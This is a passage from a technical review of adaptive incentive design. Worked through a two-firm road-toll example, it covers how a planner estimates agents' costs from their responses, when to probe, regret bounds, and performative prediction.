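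Under the third pair of tolls, the firms would choose (-1, 3) if trips had no lower limit, which would give the equation 3a - b - c = 0 and the same three coefficients. Since firm 1 can't make a negative number of trips, it makes none, and firm 2 chooses 250 trips instead of 300. Firm 2's equation still holds, because firm 2 is not at a limit. The estimator of Vasileiou and colleagues uses a response only when no agent is at a limit, so it would discard this valid equation for firm 2.

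The authority doesn't need to know all three coefficients to set the right toll. It only needs firm 2's marginal nominal cost at the target, a + b - c, which equals -2. The coefficients (1, 1, 4) and (2, 1, 5) both give this value, and therefore the same toll. An authority that observed firm 2 only at the target would find the right toll but could never tell the two sets of coefficients apart. This also explains how Ting's simulations could produce the correct incentive from wrong parameters.

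### Estimating preferences from behaviour alone

The work on inverse games mentioned earlier, also called inverse game theory, has to estimate the agents' costs without changing the incentives. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes the links between inverse game theory and econometrics, where researchers have recently used such methods to infer how much bidders in online auctions value what they bid for.

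The main difficulty is that many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. In an extreme example from *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026), every outcome is worth zero to the players, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. The paper therefore estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the data instead of picking one. Under stronger assumptions, a single answer is possible. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies two players who choose better options more often but not always, and whose payoffs are weighted sums of known features. It gives a rank condition on the observed behaviour that is necessary and sufficient for recovering the weights.

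Even with plenty of data, behaviour may reveal preferences only up to scale. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) therefore fix the scale in advance, for example by requiring the weights to add up to one. They also point out that a fitted model can predict behaviour perfectly even when its parameters are wrong.

Payments remove the problem of scale. On a toll-free day, firm 2's equation is 2a + b - c = 0, which the coefficients (2, 1, 5), (4, 2, 10) and (0, 0, 0) all satisfy. A toll on firm 1 alone adds the equation 2.5a - c = 0. The two equations fix the proportions 2 : 1 : 5 but still allow any multiple. Only a toll on firm 2 makes the right-hand side nonzero, which sets the scale of firm 2's coefficients in money. The authority therefore needs both kinds of toll to recover all three coefficients.

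The planner can't infer costs that don't depend on an agent's own action, like the depot rent in the previous section, from that agent's responses. Vasileiou and colleagues leave these costs out of their model. This matters when the planner wants to minimize the agents' total costs. Suppose firm 1's lorries raised firm 2's insurance premium by the same amount however many trips firm 2 made. An authority that relied only on the firms' responses would leave this harm out of its target.

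Feik and colleagues report that even small errors in the observations can lead methods that rely on first-order conditions to degenerate estimates. They propose a different loss, the total amount that the players could have gained if each had changed only its own action. In the first round of the toll example, the guess c_2 = 4 implies that firm 2 should have made 117 trips instead of 167, which would have saved it 0.25. When the cost is quadratic and the action is not at the edge of its allowed range, this gain is the squared error in marginal cost divided by twice the second derivative of the cost. The two losses are therefore closely related, but the new one accounts for how much a mistake raises the agent's cost.

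Feik and colleagues minimize their loss with mirror descent. In simulated competition between 20 firms in seven markets, their method stayed accurate with noisy data, while the first-order method produced degenerate estimates. This test gives some reason to be careful with the squared loss in Ratliff and Fiez's algorithm. But the data included no incentives, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain once payments fix the scale.

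Bertsimas and colleagues distinguish what economists call structural estimation, in which the researcher assumes that the model is true and tries to find its real parameters, from their own aim, which is only to find a model that predicts behaviour well. Good predictions are usually enough for a planner with one fixed target.

Unlike most of this work, *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies a principal who learns the agents' utilities while the agents are still learning and not yet in equilibrium. The principal can pay the agents and send them signals to make their behaviour informative.

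### Agents who follow an updating rule

In Ratliff and Fiez's second version of the agents, each one follows a rule that turns past actions and the current incentive into its next action. The planner knows the form of the rule but not its weights:

next x_i = (weighted sum of known functions of past actions) + (effect of the incentive).

Gradient play has this form, and so does fictitious play in simple games such as the one between the two firms. The planner subtracts the known effect of the incentive from the observed action, and the remainder gives one linear equation in the weights. It then updates the weights as before, but without the curvature inequalities, because the agent may not be at a minimum of its cost.

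The choice of response model can greatly change the estimates. In the earlier example, where each firm responded to the other's traffic of the day before, traffic was (2, 2.5) on the first day and (0.75, 1.5) on the second. Treating the second day's traffic as an equilibrium gave c = (3, 3.75). An authority that knew the response rule would instead add twice each firm's second-day trips to the other firm's first-day trips. It would get c_1 = 2(0.75) + 2.5 = 4 and c_2 = 2(1.5) + 2 = 5, which are the true values.

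The incentives change too, because the planner now tries to reach the target on the next move. Suppose the firms use gradient play and each day reduce their trips by a quarter of their marginal cost. They start from (1, 2), where both marginal nominal costs are zero. To bring firm 2 down to 100 trips in one day, the authority needs a toll slope of 4, since 2 - 4/4 = 1. It charges firm 1 nothing that day, because firm 1 is already at its target. The next day it has to switch to the equilibrium slopes (1, 2) to keep both firms at their targets.

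Firm 2's slope therefore starts at twice its final value. A firm that thought ahead would see that the high toll was temporary and might wait for it to fall, but a myopic firm doesn't. In the equilibrium version, the planner can check the rank condition from the previous section before it starts, to confirm that a suitable incentive exists. The myopic version recalculates the incentive for each move, so the condition depends on the agents' latest actions and the planner can check it only as they arrive.

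### Convergence with exact observations

Ratliff and Fiez first prove that the prediction error goes to zero. Let V be half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. If the step size isn't too large, V falls every round by at least a constant ε times the squared prediction error. Since V can't become negative, the squared prediction errors over all rounds add up to at most V_0/ε, where V_0 is the starting value of V.

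In the example with one unknown, V_0 = 0.5 and the formula for ε gives η - η²/2 = 0.375, so the bound is 4/3. The actual squared errors are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which also sum to 4/3. The formula allows any step size between 0 and 2. Beyond 2, the guesses would move further from 5 each time.

For myopic agents, this result is enough for the planner to reach the target. The planner chose the incentive that made the predicted next action equal the target, so the agent misses the target by the prediction error. If the authority in the gradient-play example guessed c_2 = 4, it would set firm 2's slope at 3 and see 125 trips instead of 100. Both the prediction error and the distance from the target would be 0.25. As the prediction errors vanish, the actions approach the target and the payments approach their desired values, even if the weights are wrong.

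Ratliff and Fiez also need persistence of excitation to show that the weight estimates themselves become correct. Under this condition, they prove that the estimates converge exponentially to the true weights when the planner uses ordinary squared distance. They don't prove this for the other distances that mirror descent allows.

The paper's condition is stricter than necessary. It requires every response to contain information about every possible error in the weights. An agent with one action gives only one equation per round, so this is impossible if the agent has two or more unknown weights. Taken literally, the exponential result then covers only one unknown per agent. The usual condition in adaptive control requires only that every sufficiently long run of rounds be informative as a whole, which is enough for exponential convergence of the gradient update. Together, the three pairs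 of tolls above are informative in this sense, although no single pair is.

When agents play an equilibrium, an error in the weights makes the planner miss the target less directly, by producing a wrong incentive that moves the equilibrium. Ratliff and Fiez use the implicit function theorem to prove that, once the estimate is close enough to the truth, the real game has an equilibrium near the target. Its distance from the target is at most a constant times the error in the weights. In the example with one unknown, the distance is about 0.745 times the error in c_2. When the weights converge exponentially, the nearby equilibrium therefore approaches the target exponentially too.

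This proof relies on accurate weights, but under a stronger condition accurate predictions would be enough. When the prediction errors are small, the observed actions nearly satisfy the equilibrium conditions of the game that the planner has estimated. The planner designed the incentive so that the target satisfies those conditions exactly. If the estimated costs always satisfy diagonal strict convexity with a fixed margin, the observed actions must therefore be close to the target. So a planner that restricts its estimates to such costs can reach the target without learning the true weights.

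Without such a condition there may be several equilibria, and Ratliff and Fiez don't prove that the agents will choose the one near the target. The stability constraint from the previous section helps only if the agents follow their own gradients and start near the target. Having several equilibria mainly affects the planner's ability to steer the agents. It is less of a problem for estimation, because the same first-order equation holds at any interior equilibrium they choose. Vasileiou and colleagues assume a unique equilibrium and leave games with several equilibria, or none, to future work.

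### Noisy observations

Ratliff and Fiez then add a random error with mean zero and variance σ² to each equation. If the step size shrinks over time, but not too fast, and the responses vary enough, the average squared prediction error converges to σ². A planner that knew the true weights would do no better, because it couldn't predict the random error either.

When only c_2 is unknown, a shrinking step size of 1/k in round k makes the authority's guess the average of all its readings so far, which converges to 5. If the step size stays at 0.5, the guess keeps varying around 5, with a long-run variance of σ²/3.

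When there is noise, Ratliff and Fiez prove that the distance between the estimated and true weights converges, but in general they don't prove that it converges to zero. They explicitly leave that question open. It matters for agents who play an equilibrium, because the result that places an equilibrium near the target requires the estimated weights to be close to the true ones.

Vasileiou and colleagues closed this gap for games with a unique equilibrium. They replaced the gradient step with recursive least squares, which uses all past equations instead of only the latest one. They proved that, with noise of the same general kind, the estimates converge to the true weights as long as the data contain enough information about every combination of weights.

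These results depend on where the noise comes from. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, explains the assumption that the noise is independent of the response. The agents respond to the true incentive, but a separate body estimates their preferences and sees only a noisy record of that incentive. This description would fit a statistical office that worked from badly kept toll records, but not disturbances that affect the agents themselves, such as a day when a firm has unusually many orders.

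Such disturbances cause the least-squares bias mentioned earlier. Its size is easy to calculate for a firm alone on a road. Let its marginal nominal cost be ax - c, where c varies at random from day to day. The authority varies the toll at random, independently of c, and uses least squares to fit a line that predicts the toll from the number of trips. On average over many days, the estimate of a is

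a × (variance of the toll) / (variance of the toll + variance of c).

If the two variances are equal, the authority's estimate will be half the true value. In this linear case, the authority could avoid the bias by regressing trips on tolls instead. But when marginal costs are curved, the coefficients of that regression are not the unknown weights.

Vasileiou and colleagues correct the bias by announcing the same incentive three times. The disturbances are independent each time, so the estimator can combine the first two responses without their disturbances reinforcing each other. It uses the third response only to check that the actions are far enough from the edge. The correction requires that the disturbances be bounded and that the agents' costs otherwise stay the same across the three announcements.

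*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends estimation to agents whose actions have lasting effects. In the main example, countries emit pollution that crosses borders. Each round is a season of several periods. The planner announces payments that depend on the state of the environment and on each agent's actions, and the agents then plan their actions for the whole season. The planner observes the states and actions with errors and updates its estimates of the agents' preferences before the next season. Zhang and colleagues correct for the bias that these errors cause and prove that the estimates converge to the true preferences. They assume the planner knows exactly how actions affect the environment, so it has to learn only what the agents want.

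### Simulated price competition

Ratliff and Fiez tested their algorithm on two simulated firms that compete on price. A regulator wants one firm to charge 5 and the other 7. Demand also depends on an economic indicator τ, which varies randomly around 5. The firms and the regulator can see τ. The setting comes from Bertsimas and colleagues, who had used price competition to estimate demand from observed prices.

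In the first run, the firms used gradient play and the regulator knew the correct form of their marginal revenue, which was linear in the two prices. Each firm's incentive was a weighted sum of three bell-shaped functions of its own price. Prices reached the target almost immediately, apart from small movements caused by τ, while the parameter estimates took much longer to come within 0.01 of the true values. Once prices had settled near the target, each new response added little information. The regulator learned the parameters faster when τ varied more, and using more incentive functions could bring prices to the target sooner.

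The numbers in this run don't correspond to a plausible market. Firm 1's marginal revenue corresponds to a demand of -1.2x_1 - 0.5x_2 + τ, and firm 2's to 0.3x_1 - x_2 + τ. At the target prices and the average value of τ, demand would be -4.5 for firm 1 and -0.5 for firm 2. Without the regulator, prices would settle at about 1.5 and 2.7, where demand is positive. The run therefore tests whether the algorithm can steer a known type of updating rule, but provides little evidence about regulating prices.

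In the next runs, the regulator used a wrong model, which predicted each firm's next price from three bell-shaped functions of the prices, and didn't know which rule the firms followed. Ratliff and Fiez simulated gradient play, best responses to the other firm's last price, and fictitious play. Prices reached the target in all three cases, though more slowly with fictitious play. In a final run, they added the logarithm of each firm's own price and a constant to its marginal revenue, which makes demand positive at the target. Prices still converged to the target with the same wrong model.

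A wrong model can work, as in the example of the two-firm road. Suppose the authority believes that firm 1's lorries have no effect on firm 2 and that firm 2's marginal nominal cost is 2x_2 - c. It knows firm 1's cost and updates only c. Its estimate of c converges to 4 instead of 5, because firm 1's 100 trips have the same effect on firm 2 as reducing c by 1. The authority then charges firm 2 the correct slope of 2, and both firms make 100 trips.

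If the authority moves the target to (0.5, 0.5), the same estimate gives firm 2 a slope of 3 when it needs 3.5. Firm 2 makes 83 trips instead of 50, and the authority has to correct its estimate again. Ratliff and Fiez's simulations don't test this because the regulator's target was fixed.

Vasileiou and colleagues had less success with a wrong model. When they approximated trigonometric costs with polynomials, the error in the incentives settled above zero. This is probably because their planner updates its estimate only during experiments, which spread the responses over a wide range. The planner therefore fits the polynomial to the whole range and doesn't correct the errors observed at the target. Ratliff and Fiez's regulator keeps updating near the target, so its model only has to be accurate there.

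The estimated parameters can also be wrong when the model is correct. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (2022) applied the method of Bertsimas and colleagues to simulated price competition between two firms. The fitted parameters for firm 1 differed from the true ones, although both explained the observed prices. A regulator that saw only those prices would have had no reason to prefer the true parameters.

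## Deciding when to experiment and when to use the estimate

Once the road authority has found the toll slopes (1, 2), both firms make the target 100 trips a day, so the authority has no reason to change anything. But it then observes firm 2 only at that target, and from those data it can learn only that a + b - c = -2. The coefficients (1, 2, 5) fit as well as the true ones, (2, 1, 5), but they imply that firm 2 minds its own extra lorries less, and the other firm's lorries more, than it really does.

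The mistake does no harm while the target stays at (1, 1). But suppose engineers strengthen the bridge and the authority now wants 200 trips from firm 1 and 100 from firm 2. At (2, 1), firm 2's true marginal nominal cost is 2 + 2 - 5 = -1, so its toll needs a slope of 1. The wrong coefficients give 1 + 4 - 5 = 0, so the authority charges firm 2 no toll. Even if the authority sets firm 1's slope correctly (at -1, a subsidy), each firm makes 167 trips.

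The authority therefore needs to know all three coefficients if its target changes with the weather or the state of the bridge. Unless something else makes the traffic vary, it can learn them only by sometimes setting tolls it believes are wrong. This is the trade-off between exploration (trying things to learn) and exploitation (using what one already knows).

### How much variation is enough

Let ξ_t be the list of derivatives that multiplies an agent's unknown weights in round t. For firm 2 it is (x_2, x_1, -1). If the authority's weights are wrong by d, its prediction is wrong by ξ_t · d, so an error with ξ_t · d = 0 is invisible in that round. The responses are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a number ε > 0 such that, in every run of T consecutive rounds,

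Σ (ξ_t · d)^2 ≥ ε for every d of length 1.

The sum must be nonzero for every d, so that every possible error shows up at some step in the window. Equivalently, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ ξ_t ξ_t^T is at least ε. The overly strict condition in Ratliff and Fiez's preprint is the case T = 1.

The three pairs of tolls in the previous section, with traffic of (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 2.5), give a matrix with eigenvalues of about 0.055, 1.2 and 15. All are positive, but the smallest corresponds to errors that raise all three coefficients together, which are hard to detect from these data. If each equation contains noise with variance σ², the estimate has a variance of about 18σ² in that direction.

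When several weights are unknown, persistent excitation conflicts with getting traffic to settle at its target. As traffic settles at (1, 1), ξ_t settles at (1, 1, -1), and the authority can no longer detect errors in its estimates if the errors in a and b add up to the error in c. Persistent excitation can hold for ever only if something outside the scheme keeps moving the agents, as the demand shocks did in Ratliff and Fiez's price simulations.

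They also simulated a game between two coupled oscillators, a kind of model that engineers use for power networks. Each player picks an angle x_i on a circle and has the nominal cost

-θ_i cos(x_i) + cos(x_i - x_j),

so it wants to be near zero but far from the other player. The planner doesn't know θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = 1.05. Without incentives, the game has two stable equilibria, near (1.1, -1.0) and (-1.1, 1.0). The preprint's text gives the planner's target as (1.8, -0.5), and a figure caption gives it as (-1.8, 0.5). The costs stay the same when both angles change sign, so the two versions are mirror images.

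In the first run, the planner found incentives that made the target the only stable equilibrium, but its estimate of θ_2 apparently never reached the true value. In the second run, it also penalized large incentives (regularization). Both estimates then converged, but a second stable equilibrium appeared. Going by the signs in the caption, this equilibrium is at (1.4, -0.9), and players who start on the wrong side of the circle will end up there.

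The incentives explain the second equilibrium. In the first run, player 1 received about 0.94 at the target and less farther away, which made the target more attractive than anywhere else. Regularization removed this part of the incentive. Ratliff and Fiez describe the result as a trade-off between having a single equilibrium and how much the planner is willing to spend.

The preprint says the estimate likely failed because excitation fell away in the first run. This is not entirely convincing, because each player has only one unknown weight, and its derivative term, sin(x_i), is about 0.97 for player 1 and -0.48 for player 2 at the target. Since neither value is zero, players who stayed at the target should have revealed both weights. The preprint also reports the loss of excitation for player 1, although the estimate that failed was player 2's.

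Ratliff and Fiez mention adding noise as one way to restore excitation, but they don't work out how much noise the planner needs or how much it would worsen the planner's results.

### When to probe

Vasileiou and colleagues answer both questions with RAID (no-regret adaptive incentive design), an algorithm that relies on a weaker condition than persistent excitation. Let λ(t) be the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of ξξ^T over all usable responses up to round t. Under persistent excitation, λ(t) grows in proportion to t. For least squares, it is enough that λ(t) grows faster than log t, because the squared error in the weights is at most a constant times log t / λ(t). The planner can therefore experiment less and less often, as long as it never stops completely.

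The planner keeps a matrix S, the inverse of that sum. Apart from a factor for the noise, S is the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights, and its trace (the sum of the diagonal) measures the total uncertainty. In each round the planner does the following:

1. It compares the trace of S with 1/(t^β log t), where β is a number it has chosen between 1/2 and 1.
2. If the trace is larger, the planner probes. It draws each agent's slope from a normal distribution with mean zero and observes the response. If any agent is at the edge of its range, it discards the response. Otherwise it updates S and the weights.
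3. If the trace is smaller, the planner sets the slopes that would be right if its estimate were true. It doesn't update the estimate in these rounds.

The update is recursive least squares:

new θ_i = θ_i + S ξ (y_i - ξ · θ_i).

Here S already includes the new response. The gradient step in the previous section used a fixed step size η instead of S. With S, the planner makes large corrections in directions it knows little about and small ones elsewhere.

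The planner doesn't have to know in advance which tolls would drive an agent to the edge, since it can see this from the agent's response. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that, even after the discards, probes on average add information about every combination of weights. The proof only requires that the random slopes sometimes fall close to the right ones, which a normal distribution guarantees wherever the right ones are.

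So λ(t) grows in proportion to the number of probes, and the planner probes about t^β log t times in t rounds. With a constant of proportionality of 1 and β = 1/2, it would probe in about 22% of the first 1,000 rounds, 9% of the first 10,000 and 1.4% of the first million.

The constant can be much less favourable. If the authority probed firm 2 only by repeating the three pairs of tolls above, the trace of S after t days would be 57/t, which falls below the threshold 1/(√t log t) only after about 570,000 days. Random tolls can be more informative than these three pairs, and the planner could multiply the threshold by a constant without changing the growth rates. But the theory doesn't determine that constant, so a real authority would have to choose it.

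Larger probes also produce fewer usable responses. Both firms stay on the road on about 91% of probing days if the slopes have a variance of 1, but on only 47% if the variance is 10, as in the paper's simulations. The authority discards the responses from the other days. Since the random slopes average zero, a typical probing day also resembles the old toll-free road, with about 300 lorries on a bridge built for 200. RAID has no constraint to prevent this overcrowding.

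### What the regret bound means

Vasileiou and colleagues measure the planner's regret against a planner that knew the agents' costs from the start. If g_t is the gap between the planner's objective in round t and its best possible value, their regret is the sum of the squared gaps,

R_t = g_1^2 + ... + g_t^2.

With β = 1/2, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls at least as fast as t^(-1/2) and that R_t grows no faster than t^(1/2) log t, both with probability one. The bound on the error therefore falls as t^(-1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

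The proof treats the two kinds of round separately. There are about t^β log t probing rounds, and the average loss in each is bounded. In the other rounds, the planner misses its target by at most a constant times the error in the weights. The squared misses are therefore at most of order t^(-β), and their sum is at most of order t^(1-β). When β is at least 1/2, the probing rounds contribute the larger term in the bound.

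Most planners would care about the gaps themselves, not their squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a first answer:

g_1 + ... + g_t ≤ √(t R_t).

With β = 1/2, the right-hand side grows as t^(3/4) √(log t). This is slower than t, so the average gap still goes to zero, but much more slowly than in the squared version.

Treating the two kinds of round separately again gives a sharper bound. The probing rounds still contribute t^β log t. The contribution of the remaining rounds depends on the shape of the objective near its optimum. If the objective has a kink at the optimum, as it does when it includes a fixed fine for every lorry above the bridge's limit, it rises in proportion to the distance from the optimum. The gaps are then of order t^(-β/2) and add up to order t^(1-β/2). With β = 1/2, the total is of order t^(3/4). The planner would do better with β = 2/3, which gives a total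 of order t^(2/3) log t.

If the objective is smooth, its slope is zero at the optimum, and it rises only with the square of the distance from the optimum. The gaps are then of order t^(-β), and with β = 1/2 their plain sum grows as t^(1/2) log t, so the published rate also holds for plain gaps.

The road authority's objective is smooth. If its guess of c_2 is too low by 0.2, the objective is about 0.084 above its minimum, and if the guess is too low by 0.1, the gap is about 0.023. On a probing day when both slopes happen to be zero, the gap is 1. This equals the total gap from about 44 days with the smaller error, or about 1,900 days if the gaps are squared before they are added. A planner that used squared gaps to measure its performance would therefore be too reluctant to experiment.

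### When the agents' own costs vary

These results assume that the noise affects only the planner's record of the incentives. If c varies from day to day, least squares is biased, as the previous section showed for a single firm with marginal nominal cost ax - c. Least squares estimates a by dividing var(p)/a, the negative of the covariance of tolls and trips, by the variance of trips. The variance of trips is too large because it includes the variation caused by c. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

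If the authority announces each toll on two separate days, it can replace the variance of trips with the covariance between the two days' trips. The toll is the same on both days but the disturbances are independent, so this covariance is var(p)/a^2 and the estimate is a.

The first two of Vasileiou and colleagues' three announcements remove the bias in this way. The planner uses the third to check whether responses are at the edge of the feasible range, because checking with the first two would select days by their disturbances and bring the bias back. If the third response is far enough inside the range, bounded disturbances can't have pushed the first two to the edge.

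The rates stay the same, but the method needs more rounds, because every probe takes three and a wide safety margin can rule out many responses. In the paper's simulation, three agents choose actions between -1 and 1, the disturbances are at most 0.1, and the margin is 0.7. The planner therefore uses a probe only if all three actions in the third response are within 0.3 of zero, a region that fills 2.7% of the cube of possible actions. The paper's stated condition allows a margin of up to 1.73, but any margin above 1 would discard every response, because no point in the cube is more than 1 from the edge.

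The regret in this setting also uses a weaker benchmark, a planner that sets the right incentives but faces the same disturbances. The regret counts only the first of the three announcements in each probing round, which changes the total by at most a constant factor.

Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that the disturbances could also represent errors in the planner's model of the agents. The correction does not really cover this case, because it relies on disturbances being independent from one announcement to the next, and a wrong model produces the same error each time the planner announces the same toll.

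### Two simulations of RAID

In the main simulation, each of the three agents has a cubic cost. The planner wants every agent to choose 0.5 and estimates ten coefficients for each agent. Over ten runs, the error in the coefficients and the average regret fell at the predicted rates, both with noise in the records and with disturbances in the agents' own costs. The estimates also converged when the measurement noise was always either 0.1 or -0.1, so the learning came from the probes rather than from accidental variation in the noise.

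This test is fairly easy because the planner's model has the right form and the agents affect one another in exactly opposite ways. For example, a rise in agent 2's action raises agent 1's marginal cost, and an equal rise in agent 1's action lowers agent 2's marginal cost by the same amount. These effects cancel in the condition for a unique equilibrium, so the condition would hold however strongly the agents interacted.

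In the other simulation, the planner's model is wrong because it uses third-degree polynomials to approximate the players' marginal costs, which are made of sines. The players are the two oscillators again, but with θ = (6, 5) and angles limited to between -1 and 1. Each player's pull towards zero is now much stronger than its push away from the other, and there is only one equilibrium. The planner wants the players to choose (0.5, -0.2), with payments of zero at that point.

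As the previous section mentioned, the error in the incentives levelled off above zero. If that error moves the players off target by a fixed amount, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the no-regret guarantee no longer holds. The remaining loss may be small, since polynomials approximate sines well over this range. A Taylor polynomial of the same degree would match both slopes at the target to within 0.002.

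RAID does not use the misses that the planner sees between probes. A planner that distrusts its model could use them to correct the slopes directly, and would then reach its current target without a correct model.

### Agents who don't interact, and agents with a past

A simpler predecessor of RAID, from Vasileiou and colleagues in April 2026, assumes that each agent's costs depend only on its own actions. This assumption may be reasonable for households that schedule their electricity use. The planner charges each agent a plain price per unit and keeps a separate matrix S for each one, so it can probe one household while leaving the others on their usual prices.

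There is also much less to learn when agents' costs are separate. With quadratic marginal costs, the model of an agent who doesn't interact with anyone has three unknown weights. In a game of ten agents who may all affect one another, the full polynomial model has 66 weights for each agent.

The April paper defines regret as the summed squared distance between the agents' actions and the planner's target. It proves that regret grows no faster than t^β log t when β is at least 2/3, so the best guaranteed rate is t^(2/3) log t. The proof seems to work for β down to 1/2, the lower limit in the later paper.

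The simulations matched the predicted rates over 100 runs with three agents, but a planner may have to wait a long time for those rates to apply. When the random prices had a variance of only 0.5, information accumulated so slowly that the average regret hardly fell during the whole simulation. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that the planner should consider its time horizon when choosing the size of its probes, but they leave a finite-time analysis to future work.

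In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to their seasonal game, in which actions have lasting effects, the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. In season h, the planner announces the incentives that its current estimate recommends, plus a random change whose size shrinks as h^(-κ), so it doesn't set aside separate rounds for probing. It also caps the recommended incentives at a slowly rising limit, so that a bad early estimate can't lead to very large payments.

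Errors in the observed actions and states make the squared observations too large, on average, by the variance of the errors. Zhang and colleagues subtract this variance to correct the resulting bias. This avoids repeated announcements but, unlike the method with three announcements, requires the planner to know the variance.

| Setting | How the planner probes | What the regret adds up | Best guaranteed growth |
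|---|---|---|---|
| agents don't affect one another | occasional rounds, agent by agent | squared distance from the target | t^(2/3) log t |
| agents interact within a round | occasional rounds, all agents together | squared gaps in the objective | t^(1/2) log t |
| agents interact over a season | small changes every season | plain gaps in social cost | H^(2n/(2n+1)) log log H |

In the last row, H is the number of seasons and n is the number of variables describing the environment's state. With n = 2, the bound on the average regret falls roughly as H^(-1/5), so halving the bound takes about 32 times as many seasons. With n = 10, it takes about two million times as many. The method may do better in practice than these upper bounds, but the bounds guarantee little for large systems.

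Whether continual small probes are better than occasional large ones depends on how the planner measures loss. Near the road authority's target, a random change of size s in the slopes causes a loss of about s² and provides information in proportion to s². A hundred changes of size 0.1 therefore cause about as much loss and provide about as much information as one change of size 1. Compared with the one large change, the hundred small changes cause only a hundredth of the loss if the authority counts squared gaps, but ten times the loss if its objective has a kink.

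Small changes have another disadvantage in the seasonal game. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee information only in proportion to s^(2n) from a change of size s, or s^4 when n = 2. This is why their bounds worsen so quickly as n grows.

They tested the method on their pollution example, with three countries and two shared bodies of water. The planner wants to minimize social cost and have the payments add up to zero. With full information, it can do both exactly. Under the adaptive method, the average regret and average budget imbalance both approached zero in the simulation.

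Zhang and colleagues compared this planner with one that used its latest estimate and never probed. The second planner's estimates stopped improving while still far from the truth, and the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix hardly grew. The road authority has the same problem at (1, 1). But the paper doesn't report the second planner's regret. Every season began with the same pollution levels, so the target never changed, and a planner with wrong estimates could still have done quite well.

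The probes in this simulation also shrank slowly, as h^(-0.03). After 1,000 seasons they would still be 81% of their original size. Shrinking them as h^(-0.1), the rate that balances the two parts of the regret bound for n = 2, would have halved them by then.

### What probing costs the agents

All three papers measure the planner's regret, so an agent's losses from a random toll count only as far as the planner's objective includes them. The papers don't consider whether probing treats agents fairly, though on the road, probing affects the two firms quite differently.

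Suppose the authority draws slopes with mean zero and variance 1, and uses rules under which a firm that makes 100 trips pays nothing. If we ignore the days when a firm would leave the road, the average cost on a probing day is -1.56 for firm 1 and -4.56 for firm 2. On an ordinary day at the target, their costs are -2 and -3. So firm 1 loses from the experiments and firm 2 gains, mainly because the authority has suspended the tolls that restrained firm 2. The authority pays out an average of 1.33 a day, because each firm cuts its trips when they are expensive and adds trips when they are subsidized.

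Individual days can be much worse. If the authority draws slopes of 0 for firm 1 and -2 for firm 2, the subsidy raises firm 2's traffic to 333 trips, and firm 1 makes only 33. Firm 1's cost is then -0.11, so the experiment on firm 2 wipes out nearly all of firm 1's profit for the day.

The authority could reduce these problems by centring the random slopes on its current estimate, as Zhang and colleagues do. RAID's convergence proof would still work, because the slopes would sometimes fall close to the right ones. With slopes centred on (1, 2) and the same variance, traffic would average 200 lorries a day instead of 300. Both firms would also be about 0.56 better off on an average probing day than on an ordinary one, although firm 1 would still have bad days whenever firm 2 drew a low toll.

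## Adjusting incentives without estimating the agents' costs

If firm 2 makes too many trips, the road authority could raise that firm's toll a little, look at the traffic the next day and repeat. It would not estimate the firms' costs or run experiments. Whether it reaches the right tolls depends on how it chooses the direction of each change.

The obvious direction is the gradient of the authority's objective, but a toll affects that objective in two ways. Suppose for the moment that firm 1 has left the road. Firm 2's nominal cost is then x^2 - 5x, and under a toll of p per hundred trips it chooses x = 2.5 - p/2. Suppose also that the authority wants revenue, px, but that high tolls bring complaints, which cost it p^2/2. It minimizes

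f(p, x) = p^2/2 - px.

If the toll p rises slightly and traffic x stays the same, f changes at the rate p - x, which is the direct term. But traffic falls by half as much as the toll rises, and each unit of lost traffic costs the authority p in revenue, which adds p/2 to the rate. The sum, (p - x) + p/2, is zero at p = 1.25.

With several agents, let x(p) be the equilibrium under the tolls p, and let R be the matrix that shows how each agent's equilibrium action changes with each toll. The gradient of the planner's objective is then

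∂f/∂p + R^T ∂f/∂x.

Researchers call this total derivative the hypergradient. The planner can find R by implicit differentiation. Let g(x) be the list of the agents' marginal nominal costs and M the matrix of its derivatives, which is the matrix used earlier to check for a unique equilibrium. At an equilibrium away from the edge, g(x(p)) + p = 0. This holds for every nearby p, so the derivative of the left-hand side is also zero:

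M R + I = 0, and therefore R = -M^(-1).

For the two firms, M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and R has rows (-2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, -2/3). A toll of 1 on firm 2 therefore takes 67 of its trips off the road and adds 33 of firm 1's.

The values of c don't appear in R, so an authority that knew M could use the formula without knowing what trips are worth to the firms. But M contains the second derivatives of the agents' private costs, including how strongly the agents affect one another. Most planners don't know these derivatives, and when costs aren't quadratic, M also changes with the traffic.

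### What happens when the planner ignores the response

The simplest way to avoid needing M is to drop the second term. If the planner cares only about actions, this leaves nothing, and the tolls never change. In the revenue example it leaves p - x, so an authority that takes last month's traffic as given sets its toll equal to last month's x. Starting from zero, its tolls are 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 1.5625 and so on, approaching 1.67. The second of these, 1.25, happens to be the best toll, but the authority changes it the next month. At 1.67 the authority sees no reason to change the toll, although its objective is -1.39 there and would be -1.56 at 1.25.

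The same problem arises in machine learning when a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting it to that data changes nothing. It is performatively optimal if it does at least as well as any other model when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

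Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecaster announces a probability of 0.5 + θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which equals the probability of heads it produces. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

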